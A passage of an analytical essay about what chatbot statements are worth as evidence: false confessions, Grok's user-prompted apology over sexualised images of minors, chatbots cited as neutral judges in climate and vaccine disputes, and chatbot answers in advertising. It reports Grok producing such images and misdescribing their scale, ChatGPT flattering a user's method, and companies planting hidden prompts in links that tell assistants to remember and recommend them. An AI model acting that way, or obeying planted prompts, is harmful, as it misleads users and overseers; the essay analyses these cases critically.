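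Without the control group in the computer-crash experiment, a reader would attribute the whole 94% to the false witness, when about half the students signed anyway. Some chatbots also confess falsely at a high rate without any pressure. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used no threats or false evidence when they asked models direct questions about bad habits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about each habit. Two newer Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so on 2.5% at most. In a separate set of 11 questions about deliberately underperforming, a small Llama model falsely confessed six times, and two open models from OpenAI never did. ChatGPT's early denials suggest that it was less ready to confess, but they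 come from the same single conversation.

A better test would fix the wording in advance, since Heaton adjusted his until ChatGPT agreed. Some runs would present the final statement in the first message, with the false story about the OpenAI employee but no interrogation. If ChatGPT accepted the statement just as often, the weekend of pressure was unnecessary. Other runs would keep the pressure and leave out the story. The test could also include a blunter statement, such as "I hacked your email", to see whether ChatGPT would ever agree to that.

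Heaton would like to see an AI question itself repeatedly to produce as many confessions as possible, true or false, much as Google's AlphaZero became the top chess player by playing against itself. He suspects it would arrive at something very similar to the Reid technique. It might instead discover tricks that work only on language models, so researchers would have to test its methods on people to see whether they carry over.

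## Grok's apology and its refusal to apologise

A user on X got a complete apology from Grok with one instruction, whereas Heaton spent a weekend getting ChatGPT to accept two hedged sentences. Another X user got Grok to refuse to apologise just as easily. Many news organisations reported the apology, and some treated Grok's posts as statements by xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok and owned X at the time.

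When a user mentions Grok in a post on X, its reply appears publicly under its own account. Dupré (2026) recounts in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that an image-editing feature arrived in late December 2025, and users soon realised that Grok would undress the people in pictures. On 28 December, Grok posted a sexualised picture of two young girls at a user's request.

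### Two notes about one picture

The London Economic's *Grok says 'Meesa so sorry' for sharing indecent images of young girls* (2026) describes the exchange that led to the apology. A user asked Grok to estimate the girls' ages, and it put them in their early to mid teens. The user then asked about the legal consequences, and Grok replied that US federal law forbids making and distributing such images. The next instruction, quoted in Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), was to write "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened".

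In a note addressed to "Dear Community", Grok wrote that it deeply regretted the incident, gave the date and the estimated ages, and said that the picture violated ethical standards and potentially US law on child sexual abuse material. It called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and added that "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues". The age estimate and the legal point had come up earlier in the exchange, but someone who saw only the note could easily take them for the findings of an internal inquiry.

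Techdirt found that one reply to this note asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology". Grok again began "Dear Community", wrote, "It's just pixels, and if you can't handle innovation, maybe log off," and signed it "Unapologetically, Grok". Other users had it rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a clownish *Star Wars* character.

Nobody pressed Grok for any of this, and the apology isn't a concession, since the user wasn't disputing an earlier answer.

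The two notes come close to a controlled comparison. The system, account and picture were the same, and the main difference was the attitude the user asked for, which Grok supplied each time. The notes also contradict each other about xAI, which is reviewing what went wrong in one and "revolutionizing tech, not babysitting sensitivities" in the other. Neither is evidence that Grok regretted anything or that xAI had promised anything. The notes are both correct that Grok generated the picture, but this was already clear because the picture had appeared publicly under its account.

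The two notes are a flawed experiment because the request for defiance came second, in the same thread. Grok's input therefore probably included its own apology, and the second note copies the first one's layout. But if the apology had expressed a settled position, this order should have made a reversal harder.

### Grok's answers to questions and complaints

Grok also posted about the pictures when nobody had told it to apologise, and the paired notes are weaker evidence about those posts. On 1 January a user asked whether it had generated such pictures of minors. According to The Daily Beast, it replied that it had "reviewed recent interactions" and that there were "isolated cases". The next day it answered a user who, Futurism reports, had been flagging the problem for days. This time it wrote as if it were the company: "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them".

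Both replies are self-reports, so their value depends on what Grok could have known. Nothing in the coverage suggests that it could review its own output across X or see what xAI's engineers were doing. "Isolated" turned out to be a poor description. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, gives a total of about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, about 23,000 of them likely depicting minors. Many of these must have come after Grok's reply, so the total doesn't prove the reply was false when Grok posted it, but it does show that the reply was an unreliable guide to the scale of the problem.

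Four days after the promise of an urgent fix, Grok was still producing sexualised images. Wired reporters, quoted by Techdirt, counted at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. A New York Times analysis, placed in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), found that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. On 8 January X restricted image generation to paying users. The company made its own commitment on 14 January, announcing that it had "implemented technological measures" against such edits, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

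Grok's post is not evidence that anyone at xAI was already working on this on 2 January, though someone may have been. Grok's promises about its own behaviour were no more reliable. Ashley St. Clair, one of the women in the altered pictures, said in an interview reported by Landers, Cuevas and Craig for PBS that Grok had promised to stop making images of her and then made more.

### What news organisations reported

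Reuters based its first story on the two replies and left out the apology. *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026) quoted Grok much as reporters quote a press officer, even noting that "Grok gave no further details". When Reuters emailed xAI for comment, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies". The Canadian broadcaster CTV asked xAI whether a spokesperson or an AI had written Grok's statement, and received the same reply.

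Reuters then replaced the story with a much better one, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). Its reporters watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases. The reporters also interviewed Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro whose New Year's Eve photo had been a target. The new version drops Grok's statements and keeps xAI's, with no note explaining the change. Techdirt points out that the old headline survives in the article's web address. The old story also stayed up at outlets that had republished it, including the Toronto news channel CP24.

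Other outlets reported the apology, with varying amounts of context:

- The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026) has the apology in its headline, but tells readers in the second paragraph that a user had asked for it.
- Newsweek's headline also had Grok apologising, while CNBC reported that it "blamed" lapses in safeguards. Both are quoted in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an essay by the journalist Parker Molloy.
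- CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* calls Grok's reply about lapses an "admission" and says that Grok "has independently taken some responsibility". It doesn't mention that a user had told Grok to apologise, which makes "independently" plainly wrong.
- IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Faces Criticism After Grok Chatbox is Used* reports that the people behind the chatbot had issued an apology. They hadn't.

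Axios' *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (2026) was more careful. It reports that Grok "acknowledged" isolated cases in response to a user's post, and that xAI and X had not responded to a request for comment. It also quotes a Grok post saying that xAI could face "potential DOJ [US Department of Justice] probes or lawsuits", a statement that a company lawyer would be unlikely to approve.

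The CBS story also shows how a chatbot's sentence can be mistaken for a company's position. Grok had written "isolated" to a user on X, and xAI had not said the cases were isolated. But Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, criticised the company for it, telling CBS that "xAI saying that these cases" were isolated minimised the harm.

The stories by Reuters, Axios, CBS and The Hill don't mention the defiant note, though some may have come out before it existed. One sentence about it would have stopped most readers from taking the apology seriously.

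### The company's apology of July 2025

Reporters had some reason to think Grok's account could speak for xAI, because it had done so six months earlier. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies to users. During the episode, the account posted, "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok", which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) attributed to xAI. A few days later, a thread on the same account began by apologising for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". Gold's CNN report, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, treated it as the company's apology.

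The thread contained details that only the company could supply. As quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the team said that an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. The team said it had run experiments to find which instructions caused the trouble, and it quoted those instructions, including one telling Grok to reply "just like a human". It also published the new system prompt.

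Even then, readers had to work out who was writing. The technology site Maginative added a postscript saying that the posts "appear to be" an official statement although they came from Grok's account. The Indian trade publication afaqs (2025) instead reported that the chatbot had apologised. xAI switched the bot back on as it published the explanation, so automatic replies soon appeared under the same name. One reply, quoted by Engadget, seemed to speak for both the company and the bot. Grok told a user, "Nah, we fixed a bug", and said that the bug had turned "me" into an echo for extremist posts.

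A reporter could have noticed how the July thread differed from the January posts. The thread wasn't a reply to anybody, described Grok from the outside, and gave dates and text that outsiders could examine. The January posts answered users and contained nothing that required inside knowledge. But the line about "urgently fixing" lapses sounds a lot like the July statements, and a reporter working from a screenshot of it could easily have been misled. Opening the post on X would have shown the user's message above it.

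By January, Musk had also said publicly that Grok could not explain the company's decisions, even those about its own account. When X briefly suspended the account in August 2025, users asked Grok why, and it gave at least three contradictory explanations, according to Gizmodo (2025). One was that it had been suspended for its comments about Gaza. Musk wrote, in a post quoted by The Hill, that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended," and called the suspension a "dumb error."

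### Whether the bot stood in for the company

Molloy makes the critics' case in the most detail, and argues that a headline beginning "Grok says" leads readers to believe somebody at xAI has found the problem and is dealing with it, when the company had sent reporters only an insult. Molloy thinks the insult was the story, and proposes the headline "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'" (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). On this view, the blame falls on the bot, while the executives who decided how few restrictions to give it answer no questions. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, compares the coverage to quoting headlines from Google's search results as Google's official response.

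The critics also lean heavily on the point that Grok isn't conscious and feels no remorse, which seems to me beside the main question.

Press officers often draft apologies for things they had no part in and don't feel sorry about. Those apologies still count because somebody with authority issues them. If xAI's management had told Grok to draft an apology and then published it as the company's own, xAI would have apologised. The December note is not a company statement because a stranger on X told Grok to write it. Whether a chatbot can assert anything on its own behalf is a separate question.

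The claim that the coverage shielded xAI is partly right. A company gains if readers believe that it has apologised and is fixing the fault, particularly when it can later disown the words, as Musk did in August. But Molloy goes too far in writing that the executives "face no scrutiny whatsoever". On 2 January, the day of the first Reuters story, French ministers announced that they had reported X to prosecutors, and Axios reports that India's IT minister gave xAI 72 hours to account for itself. Officials evidently knew to seek answers from the companies rather than the chatbot. It is also not clear that this was "exactly what xAI wants", as Molloy puts it, when the bot was publicly posting that its maker might have broken the law.

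In the reporters' defence, quoting a public account accurately is ordinary journalism, and this account belonged to the company they were writing about. The technology journalist Casey Newton expressed "some sympathy" to Lorenz for reporters who asked xAI for comment without success and had only Grok's reply to print. Lorenz wrote on 6 January that nobody at the company had issued a statement, but that same day *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported one from X's safety account.

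This defence justifies printing Grok's words, but not calling them an admission or leaving out the instruction that produced them. The Hill told readers where the text came from in seven words, "after a user asked for an apology". Reporters who had no other response from xAI could have said so, as Axios did, and treated Grok's posts as more output from the product under investigation.

Musk later denied being aware that Grok had ever produced "any naked underage images", Robins-Early reports in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (2026). Grok's apology is weak evidence against this denial, because it described "sexualized attire", not nudity, and was never the company's statement. The pictures, the requests and the company's design decisions are better evidence. The lawsuits that the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia filed on 23 November 2026 concentrate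 on those decisions. They accuse Musk's companies of avoiding safeguards when they built Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026). Dupré writes that this time X responded with a lengthy statement from its own safety account.

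## Chatbots presented as neutral judges of climate and vaccine claims

In arguments about climate and vaccines, people have published chatbots' answers because a chatbot supposedly speaks for nobody and has no stake in the result, whereas news organisations passed on Grok's apology because they took it for a statement from xAI. In March 2025 a paper rejecting mainstream climate science appeared with Grok as its lead author. A few months later Steve Kirsch, an American entrepreneur who campaigns against vaccines, answered a Stanford professor's criticism with a verdict from ChatGPT, which he called "an objective third party".

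The climate authors objected to Grok's first assessment and gave it papers they had picked. Kirsch asked a leading question, praised his own work and, by his account, once asked for a judgement. The published accounts of these cases don't show anyone repeatedly pressing a chatbot over many rounds until it agreed.

### The paper with Grok as lead author

*A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (2025) argues that natural causes explain recent warming and that human emissions of carbon dioxide hardly matter. The first name on its title page is "Grok 3 beta", affiliated with xAI. The human authors are Jonathan Cohler, the retired University of Delaware professor David Legates, the astrophysicist Willie Soon, and Franklin Soon of Marblehead High School.

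According to a section at the end of the paper, Grok "wrote the entire manuscript" and the humans had "a crucial role in steering its development". They told Grok that it had overlooked recent papers by "authors like Hermann Harde and Willie Soon", and Grok then revised its assessment. They also corrected many references because Grok kept getting the details wrong.

Grok first gave a different assessment and changed it after pushback. It did not necessarily just give in, since the humans supplied new material and it is reasonable to reconsider after missing relevant research. Whether the change was justified depends partly on that material and partly on Grok's earlier assessment, which the paper leaves out. One of the two overlooked scientists was a co-author of the paper. The other, Harde, is the journal's editor-in-chief, according to an AFP story in the Bangkok Post, *Experts warn 'AI-written'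 paper is latest spin on climate change denial*. Ten of the paper's 47 references were written or co-written by at least one of the two.

The humans also write that the final version represents "Grok 3's true belief at this point in time". At most, it was the output of one long conversation, and a new chat would have started without the added papers.

Their corrections missed some mistakes. In the conclusion, the reference numbers for one paper by Harde and one by Soon lead to an ice-core study and a temperature database. The argument itself contains a more serious mistake, whether Grok or a human made it. Cohler and colleagues put human emissions at 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year and natural uptake at about 8 billion (5 by the oceans and 3 by the land), and conclude that nature "rapidly" neutralises what people add. On those figures, 2 billion tonnes a year stay in the air, and nature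 removes more carbon than it adds.

### Promotion and review

The paper came out on 21 March, and *What is peer-review?*, an article by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, describes how it spread. Cohler called it the "first-ever peer-reviewed climate science paper" on X. Science Feedback objects that virtually all credible climate papers are peer-reviewed, but Cohler presumably meant the first led by an AI, as the website Slay News described it. Slay News also said the paper "has confirmed" that climate change is "a hoax". Robert Malone, who is known for false claims about vaccines, promoted the paper in a blog post that drew more than a million views.

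In peer review, independent experts are supposed to check a paper before a journal accepts it. The journal *Science of Climate Change* belongs to the Norwegian Climate Realists and openly aims to publish work that contradicts the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. It accepted the paper 12 days after submission. The journal promises at least two reviewers on its website, but Cohler and colleagues thank "a reviewer and the editor-in-chief" for their edits. So Harde, the editor-in-chief, whose papers the humans had told Grok to take into account, apparently helped edit the paper.

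That conflict of interest is more damaging than the journal's absence from three databases of scientific literature. An obscure journal can still find a competent reviewer, so Science Feedback is wrong to infer from the absence that any reviewers were not climate experts.

Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who tracks scientific malpractice, made the most useful criticism in the AFP story. The paper identifies its datasets but includes no prompts, so readers don't know how the humans asked Grok to analyse the data. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher, added that anybody could say an AI wrote something and claim it is therefore unbiased. Another of AFP's experts dismissed the paper on the grounds that language models cannot reason. That objection has become less convincing over time, and it would apply equally to a correct paper.

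The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, rules out AI authors because software can't take responsibility for the work. This matters when somebody finds a mistake. Cohler and colleagues credit the "intellectual framework" largely to Grok, and nobody can ask the Grok instance from that conversation to defend or withdraw it.

The paper also appeared on the Alaska Legislature's website. The legislation tracker FastDemocracy lists it among the documents for a Senate State Affairs Committee meeting on 25 March, four days after publication. The file name begins "SB 120 opposition" and gives no sender. Somebody evidently submitted the paper to argue against Senate Bill 120, and the committee filed it with ordinary letters for and against. The legislature did not commission the paper, and filing it was not an endorsement. The bill would set up a climate commission,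 according to Citizen Portal's *Alaska commission implements climate change education and renewable energy initiatives* (2025), an AI-written summary that gives the bill an introduction date later than the committee's own papers.

### Kirsch consults Grok and ChatGPT

Kirsch studied electrical engineering at MIT and co-invented the optical mouse. He claims that COVID vaccines killed more people than they saved, against published estimates that they saved millions of lives. His main evidence is a method he calls KCOR, which he applies to Czech records of birth years, vaccinations and deaths. In its early form, it compares cumulative deaths among vaccinated people, $D_v(t)$, with cumulative deaths among unvaccinated people, $D_u(t)$, and divides the result by the ratio $R_0$ between the two groups in a period without COVID:

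$$K(t) = \frac{D_v(t)/D_u(t)}{R_0}.$$

For people born in 1950 he got 1.24, and concluded that the vaccine had raised deaths by 24%. This assumes that the ratio would otherwise have stayed at its baseline, which it might not have. Very ill people are less likely to get vaccinated, and as the frailest of the unvaccinated die, those who remain are healthier on average. The ratio can then rise even if the vaccine has no effect on deaths.

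In May 2025, Kirsch (2025) told his subscribers in *Revenge of the nerds* that "Grok can't find any holes in the method". He printed the leading question he had asked, which he wrote in the third person: if Kirsch's method turned out to be right, had Kirsch put the entire scientific community to shame? Grok agreed, on the condition that the method "is proven correct", and then listed objections that scientists could raise: the method hardly adjusts for differences in health and wealth between the groups, its correction for healthier people getting vaccinated is too simple, the Czech data contain errors, and nobody had peer-reviewed the work.

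Those are at least possible holes, and they appear in the same newsletter as the claim that Grok found none. Kirsch did keep the "if" when he summarized Grok's answer about embarrassing the scientists. But almost anyone who overturned a field would embarrass its scientists, so Grok's answer is not evidence that Kirsch has overturned one.

The exchange with Stanford followed that summer, and Kirsch published an edited version in *Stanford Medicine Professor Tried to Dismiss My COVID Vaccine Analysis*. Konstantina Stankovic, who chairs Stanford's department of ear, nose and throat surgery, criticised KCOR with her graduate students' help. Kirsch replied with a link to a ChatGPT conversation and told them to "go back to school", saying they had not found "a single valid point". The next message, which he labels as the students' reply, advised him to stick to established methods. It called distorting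 AI systems "quite easy to accomplish" and expressed no respect for "deceivers and con men". Kirsch's introduction attributes those words to Stankovic. He answered that the AI was an objective third party. After another message from Stankovic, he insisted that ChatGPT had rebutted her arguments "point by point", and she refused to discuss it further.

### The defence that ChatGPT only judged the arguments

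Kirsch's best defence is that he asked ChatGPT "to judge argument quality", not to agree with him. This differs from the X user's instruction to Grok to write an apology, because a chatbot asked for a judgement can still favour the other side. Kirsch also posted a link to the full conversation, and complained that Stankovic could have continued it and shown where ChatGPT went wrong. The remark about con men did not answer an argument about statistics. Chatbots can also find real errors, so a chatbot's list of errors may be worth reading whatever the user hoped for.

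If ChatGPT's points were good, Kirsch could have checked them and made them himself. By calling ChatGPT objective, he was asking Stankovic to give the points extra weight because of their source, which is justified only if ChatGPT was neutral.

There are reasons to doubt that ChatGPT was a neutral judge of KCOR. Even a request for a judgement can reveal which side the user is on, and so can stored memory. AI had also helped Kirsch to develop KCOR. In December 2025 he wrote, in a newsletter reposted as American Affidavit's *KCOR v6 enables radical transparency into vaccine data* (2025), that "AI led me astray earlier in the KCOR design process". He doesn't name the AI, but if it was ChatGPT, he had asked it to judge work it had helped with.

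Continuing the conversation would not have settled much either. If Stankovic had argued with ChatGPT until it sided with her, Kirsch could have objected that she had pressured it, and her result would have deserved no more trust than his.

The verdict's one-sidedness is another warning sign. Grok had listed several plausible objections to the method in May, yet by Kirsch's account ChatGPT found that Stankovic and her students were "wrong on every point". In December Kirsch concluded that the AI had been wrong and rebuilt KCOR to handle groups with different mixtures of healthy and sick people, which is close to one of Grok's objections. This doesn't prove that Stankovic had made the same point, but it does show that the method had a fault serious enough for its inventor to redesign it.

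Kirsch then took the new version to ChatGPT and, rather than ask for a neutral judgement, told it that the design was "awesome" and that he didn't think anyone could do better. ChatGPT replied that his summary "nails the core insight" and that the opposite assumption, which Kirsch had held until the night before, "was always backwards". It also offered to help him put the idea into "reviewer-safe language". Kirsch published the praise in the same newsletter in which he admitted that AI had misled him.

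Kirsch's critics can also get a chatbot's support. Integral World's *Newsletter Nr. 1.402* (2025) advertises an article credited to "Frank Visser / Grok", which dismisses KCOR as simplistic because it doesn't adequately account for age, other illnesses and selection bias. Those objections deserve an answer, but Grok's name doesn't strengthen them any more than it strengthened Kirsch's claims.

By June 2026 Kirsch was announcing that "even Grok admits" that no American paediatrician has observed vaccinated children to be healthier than unvaccinated ones. *Ask a Reasonable Question. Get a Stupid, Lying Answer*, a post by a sympathetic reader, jshepard, quotes Kirsch's summary of the result. Kirsch first claims that "we have no evidence from any pediatrician" that vaccinated children are healthier, which, even if true, could just mean that nobody had collected such reports. Two sentences later,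 he claims that not a single paediatrician in the country "has ever observed" that unvaccinated children are sicker. jshepard goes further still, claiming that all the paediatricians in every survey said their unvaccinated patients were healthier.

### Choosing the judge

Kirsch has also used chatbots that are much more likely to agree with him. Vaxopedia's *Misinformation About Vaccines and Autism Using AI* discusses one from 2024 that told him vaccines cause autism, although ordinary chatbots said they don't. The writer was almost certain that somebody had fed it selected anti-vaccine literature, but offered no direct evidence.

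Kirsch's recent favourite chatbot is AlterAI, which is marketed as independent and unbiased. He had offered the vaccine scientist Paul Offit a million dollars to debate him, and Offit declined, arguing that evidence should settle the matter, not a performance on a stage. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon and scathing critic of Kirsch, recounts in Science-Based Medicine (2026) that Kirsch then used AlterAI to attack Offit's reasons for declining.

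On 1 April 2026 Kirsch challenged doctors to take the entire childhood vaccine schedule in one sitting. In a later post for Science-Based Medicine, Gorski quotes AlterAI's response, which called Kirsch's post "powerful" and his reasoning "razor sharp". A chatbot that praises a user's own article may just be sycophantic, so Gorski's own test is more informative. He asked AlterAI whether vaccines cause autism, and it falsely answered that there was "compelling biological and epidemiological evidence" that they do in some children. Gorski thinks vaccines are safe, and nothing in his account suggests that he hinted at the answer he got. This was a single trial, but he reports that his other questions got similar results.

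A user may not need to push or lead AlterAI, because choosing that chatbot already largely determines the answer. Gorski suspects that AlterAI has no model of its own and passes questions to other companies' models under its own system prompt, which could tilt every answer. He couldn't find out much about who runs it, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Only Gemini named a chief executive, and Gorski didn't rely on that answer.

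Mike Adams, who runs an alternative health business, promotes a competitor to AlterAI called Enoch. When a user asked which methods were "currently being used" to depopulate the world, ChatGPT and Grok warned against the premise, while Enoch listed wi-fi radiation and contraceptives in the water supply. Euronews (2026) tested another competitor, Uncensored AI, which called the European Union "a dictatorship with better PR than China". A person who wants a particular verdict can now choose a chatbot that reliably gives it and still present the answer as what "AI says".

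Kirsch has published rules for fair public debates, which Gorski quotes in his January post. They call for a narrow question and require every participant to disclose conflicts of interest. AlterAI's website carries an endorsement from Kirsch. A human moderator with that connection to one side would have to disclose it under Kirsch's rules, and the other side could reasonably ask for a different moderator.

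### What a fair adjudication would need

A chatbot could still be a useful referee in a dispute like the one over KCOR, provided both sides agreed on the procedure before anyone saw a verdict.

The sides would first need to agree on the question and the standard. "Argument quality" is too vague, because a well-built argument can rest on a false assumption. A better question is whether KCOR gives a result close to 1 when a vaccine has no effect but healthier people are more likely to get it. The sides would also agree on how large an error counts as failure, and let the chatbot answer that it can't tell.

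Each side would then write its best case, at the same length and with access to the same data, and reply once to the other. Stankovic wrote her criticism to Kirsch, not for a judge, and had no chance to answer ChatGPT's objections before he announced the result.

A neutral tester would enter both texts from a new account with no stored memory, label them "method A" and "critique B", and leave out names, degrees and insults. It may be impossible to hide the authors completely, since a model could recognise KCOR from what people have written about it online, but renaming the method and rewording its description would help.

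The order matters too, because a model may favour whichever text it reads last. If, for example, the critique wins 16 of 20 runs when it comes second and 5 of 20 when it comes first, someone who used only one order would report a clear win for one side. The 40 runs together are almost evenly split, and the position of the text explains most of the result. Testers can also tell the model in some runs that the user wrote the method, and in others that the user wrote the critique. If the model sides with whichever text it is told the user wrote, its verdict is no evidence of which text is right.

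The sides should choose several models in advance and publish every run, not just the favourable ones.

Kirsch could reasonably object that even this procedure favours the establishment, because mainstream chatbots learned from mainstream literature and hiding the authors' names wouldn't remove a bias against people who reject it. A chatbot that sides with the medical consensus may largely be repeating it, so defenders of vaccines shouldn't count its agreement as independent confirmation. But switching to AlterAI replaces that bias with another, whose source outsiders can't inspect.

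For the climate paper, a fair test would start with Grok's first assessment, which the human authors could publish with the whole dialogue. Other people could then give new copies of the model the papers by Harde and Soon, alone in some runs and with climate scientists' replies in others. If Grok changed its assessment only when given the papers without the replies, its "true belief" would depend on who chose its reading.

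Either side of the KCOR dispute could test the method without relying on a chatbot's verdict. They could ask a chatbot to write a program that simulates a population in which the vaccine does nothing and sicker people tend to avoid it, then run KCOR on the simulated deaths. If KCOR still shows 24% more deaths, it is finding harm that isn't there. Anyone who distrusts the chatbot could read the program, change its assumptions and run it again.

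## Chatbot answers used in advertising

In June 2023, three fast-food chains used ChatGPT's answers in advertisements, each choosing a question that suited it. McDonald's asked for the most iconic burger in the world and printed the answer, the Big Mac, on billboards in São Paulo. A few days later, Burger King put up its own billboard next to one of them, with the question "And which is the biggest?" and an answer naming the Whopper. Subway followed with a billboard describing both burgers as "significantly smaller" than its Footlong sandwich, according to Famous Campaigns' *ChatGPT billboard triggers ad war between McDonald's, Burger King and Subway* (2023).

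### The burger billboards

Nobody appears to have pressed ChatGPT for these answers, so they aren't concessions. Unlike some of Senator Sanders's questions to Claude, the two burger questions didn't hint at a preferred answer in their wording. The chains only had to choose what to compare. Asking which is "most iconic" favours McDonald's because of its fame. Burger King chose size, one of the points on which it regularly tries to beat McDonald's in Brazil, according to its agency's account in Cannes Lions' *Chat GPKing* (2024). Subway compared a foot-long sandwich with two round ones. The entry for the Burger King campaign in Ads of the World's *And which one is the biggest?* (2023) says there could be only one answer.

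Burger King's agency says it added its question to McDonald's prompt. If so, ChatGPT's input already contained a question about famous burgers, and "the biggest" probably meant the biggest of those. Taken literally, the biggest burger in the world would presumably be one made to set a record. Jon Evans, an executive at the advertising research company System1, tried the questions himself for *McDonald's v Burger King* (Evans, 2023). The answers listed the Big Mac as one of several iconic burgers and did not include the Whopper among the biggest. He compares ChatGPT to the focus-group member who says what the client wants "after two hours and a few glasses of free wine". The comparison overstates the effort involved, since Burger King got its answer with one more question.

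The joke depends on the audience seeing ChatGPT as somewhat independent. If McDonald's had called the Big Mac iconic itself, it would have been a burger chain praising its own burger. Citing ChatGPT suggests that the praise came from an outside source that might have answered differently. Burger King's reply works because it asks the same supposed outsider and gets a different winner, which also shows how little the first answer was worth. Both chains printed their questions, so anyone looking at the billboards could see how they got their answers, whereas a cropped screenshot usually hides this.

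Burger King's agency chose a busy site where people were likely to photograph both billboards together, and issued a press release only after a photo had spread. Most of the public may still have missed the joke. When System1 tested the two billboards, viewers hardly noticed ChatGPT, and one participant who did wrote "YAWN". Evans reports that people read the billboards as straightforward product claims and judged them mostly by what they thought of the brand. Both scored 2.9 stars, against a British average of 2.4 for outdoor advertising.

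### Recommendations planted in a customer's assistant

Other companies have tried to make the favourable answer appear in the customer's own chat. In February 2026 Microsoft reported more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies had put the prompts in links, typically behind a button offering to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking the link opened the customer's AI assistant with a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An assistant that stored the instruction could still favour the company weeks later.

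Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many customers received a biased answer. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The prompts came from 60 days of links in email traffic, so the total shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. Microsoft also sells software that detects such links, so it has a reason to sound alarmed. Still, every company it identified was a real business, including one security vendor, and some of the prompts promoted sources of health or financial advice.

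The seller here shows nobody the answer and may never see it, unlike someone who publishes a chatbot's concession. The customer asks a sincere question, perhaps about which accounting software to buy, and gets what looks like impartial advice. Evans could expose the weakness of the burger answers by asking ChatGPT himself, but a customer who checks with an affected assistant gets the planted recommendation again, and might then tell friends in good faith that the AI recommended the product.

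Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, which may help because the stored note is part of the assistant's input. Checking the saved memories in the settings is safer.

### Whether "ChatGPT recommends us" is an endorsement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on deceptive advertising. Its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how it applies the ban to endorsements. The Guides are advisory, but the FTC can take action under the ban itself. They define an endorsement as a promotional message that "consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions, beliefs, findings, or experiences" of someone other than the advertiser.

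If a mattress company puts "ChatGPT recommends us" on its website, above a genuine answer, arguing that a chatbot has no opinions would not help it under this definition, which depends on what consumers are likely to believe. The endorser need only "appear to be an individual, group, or institution". When the FTC adopted this wording, it explained that it also covers people who write fake reviews and "non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements". It would be odd to count an invented customer as an endorser but not ChatGPT, which at least produced the words.

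A statement can be an endorsement even if the company using it paid no one. In one of the FTC's examples, an excerpt from a film critic's review becomes an endorsement only when the producer puts it in an advertisement. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's answer in a private chat would not be an endorsement, but it would probably become one if the company put it on its website.

The company might reply that people see ChatGPT as a tool, and that nobody thinks a bathroom scale endorses a diet. It could also point to the FTC's exception for obviously fictional scenes. Some evidence supports this defence for the burger billboards. Evans's viewers took them for ordinary claims by the chains, and if most people did the same, the billboards were not endorsements under the FTC's test. The defence is weaker for a website that offers ChatGPT's recommendation as the main reason to buy, because the company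 could hardly claim that customers were meant to ignore it.

The FTC's more recent *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes the tool defence harder. It warns AI companies against steering their systems contrary to consumers' reasonable expectations. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, reads it as assuming by default that consumers expect AI to be accurate. The proposal is aimed at developers, so it doesn't settle anything for an advertiser such as a mattress company. But if the FTC does assume that consumers expect accuracy, it is unlikely to accept that nobody takes a chatbot's recommendation seriously.

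### Who the endorser would be

Since the endorser is whoever *seems* to be giving the opinion, the same three words could have several:

- ChatGPT, as an apparent expert that has compared the mattresses on sale. The FTC requires an expert endorser to have examined or tested the product as thoroughly as a real expert normally would. ChatGPT has never tested a mattress, and reading about them is a poor substitute. In another FTC example, a doctor praises a drug after seeing only letters from satisfied customers or a study on rodents, and the FTC considers the endorsement likely to be deceptive.
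- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. An organisation's endorsement has to come from a process that fairly reflects its collective judgement, and presumably nobody at OpenAI has considered the mattress at all.
- The customers and reviewers whose writing ChatGPT drew on. The recommendation would then resemble a summary of customer opinion, and the company would need evidence that buyers generally get the results it describes.

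The expert reading seems the most natural, because "recommends" suggests that somebody has weighed the alternatives. That reading is also very hard for the company to satisfy.

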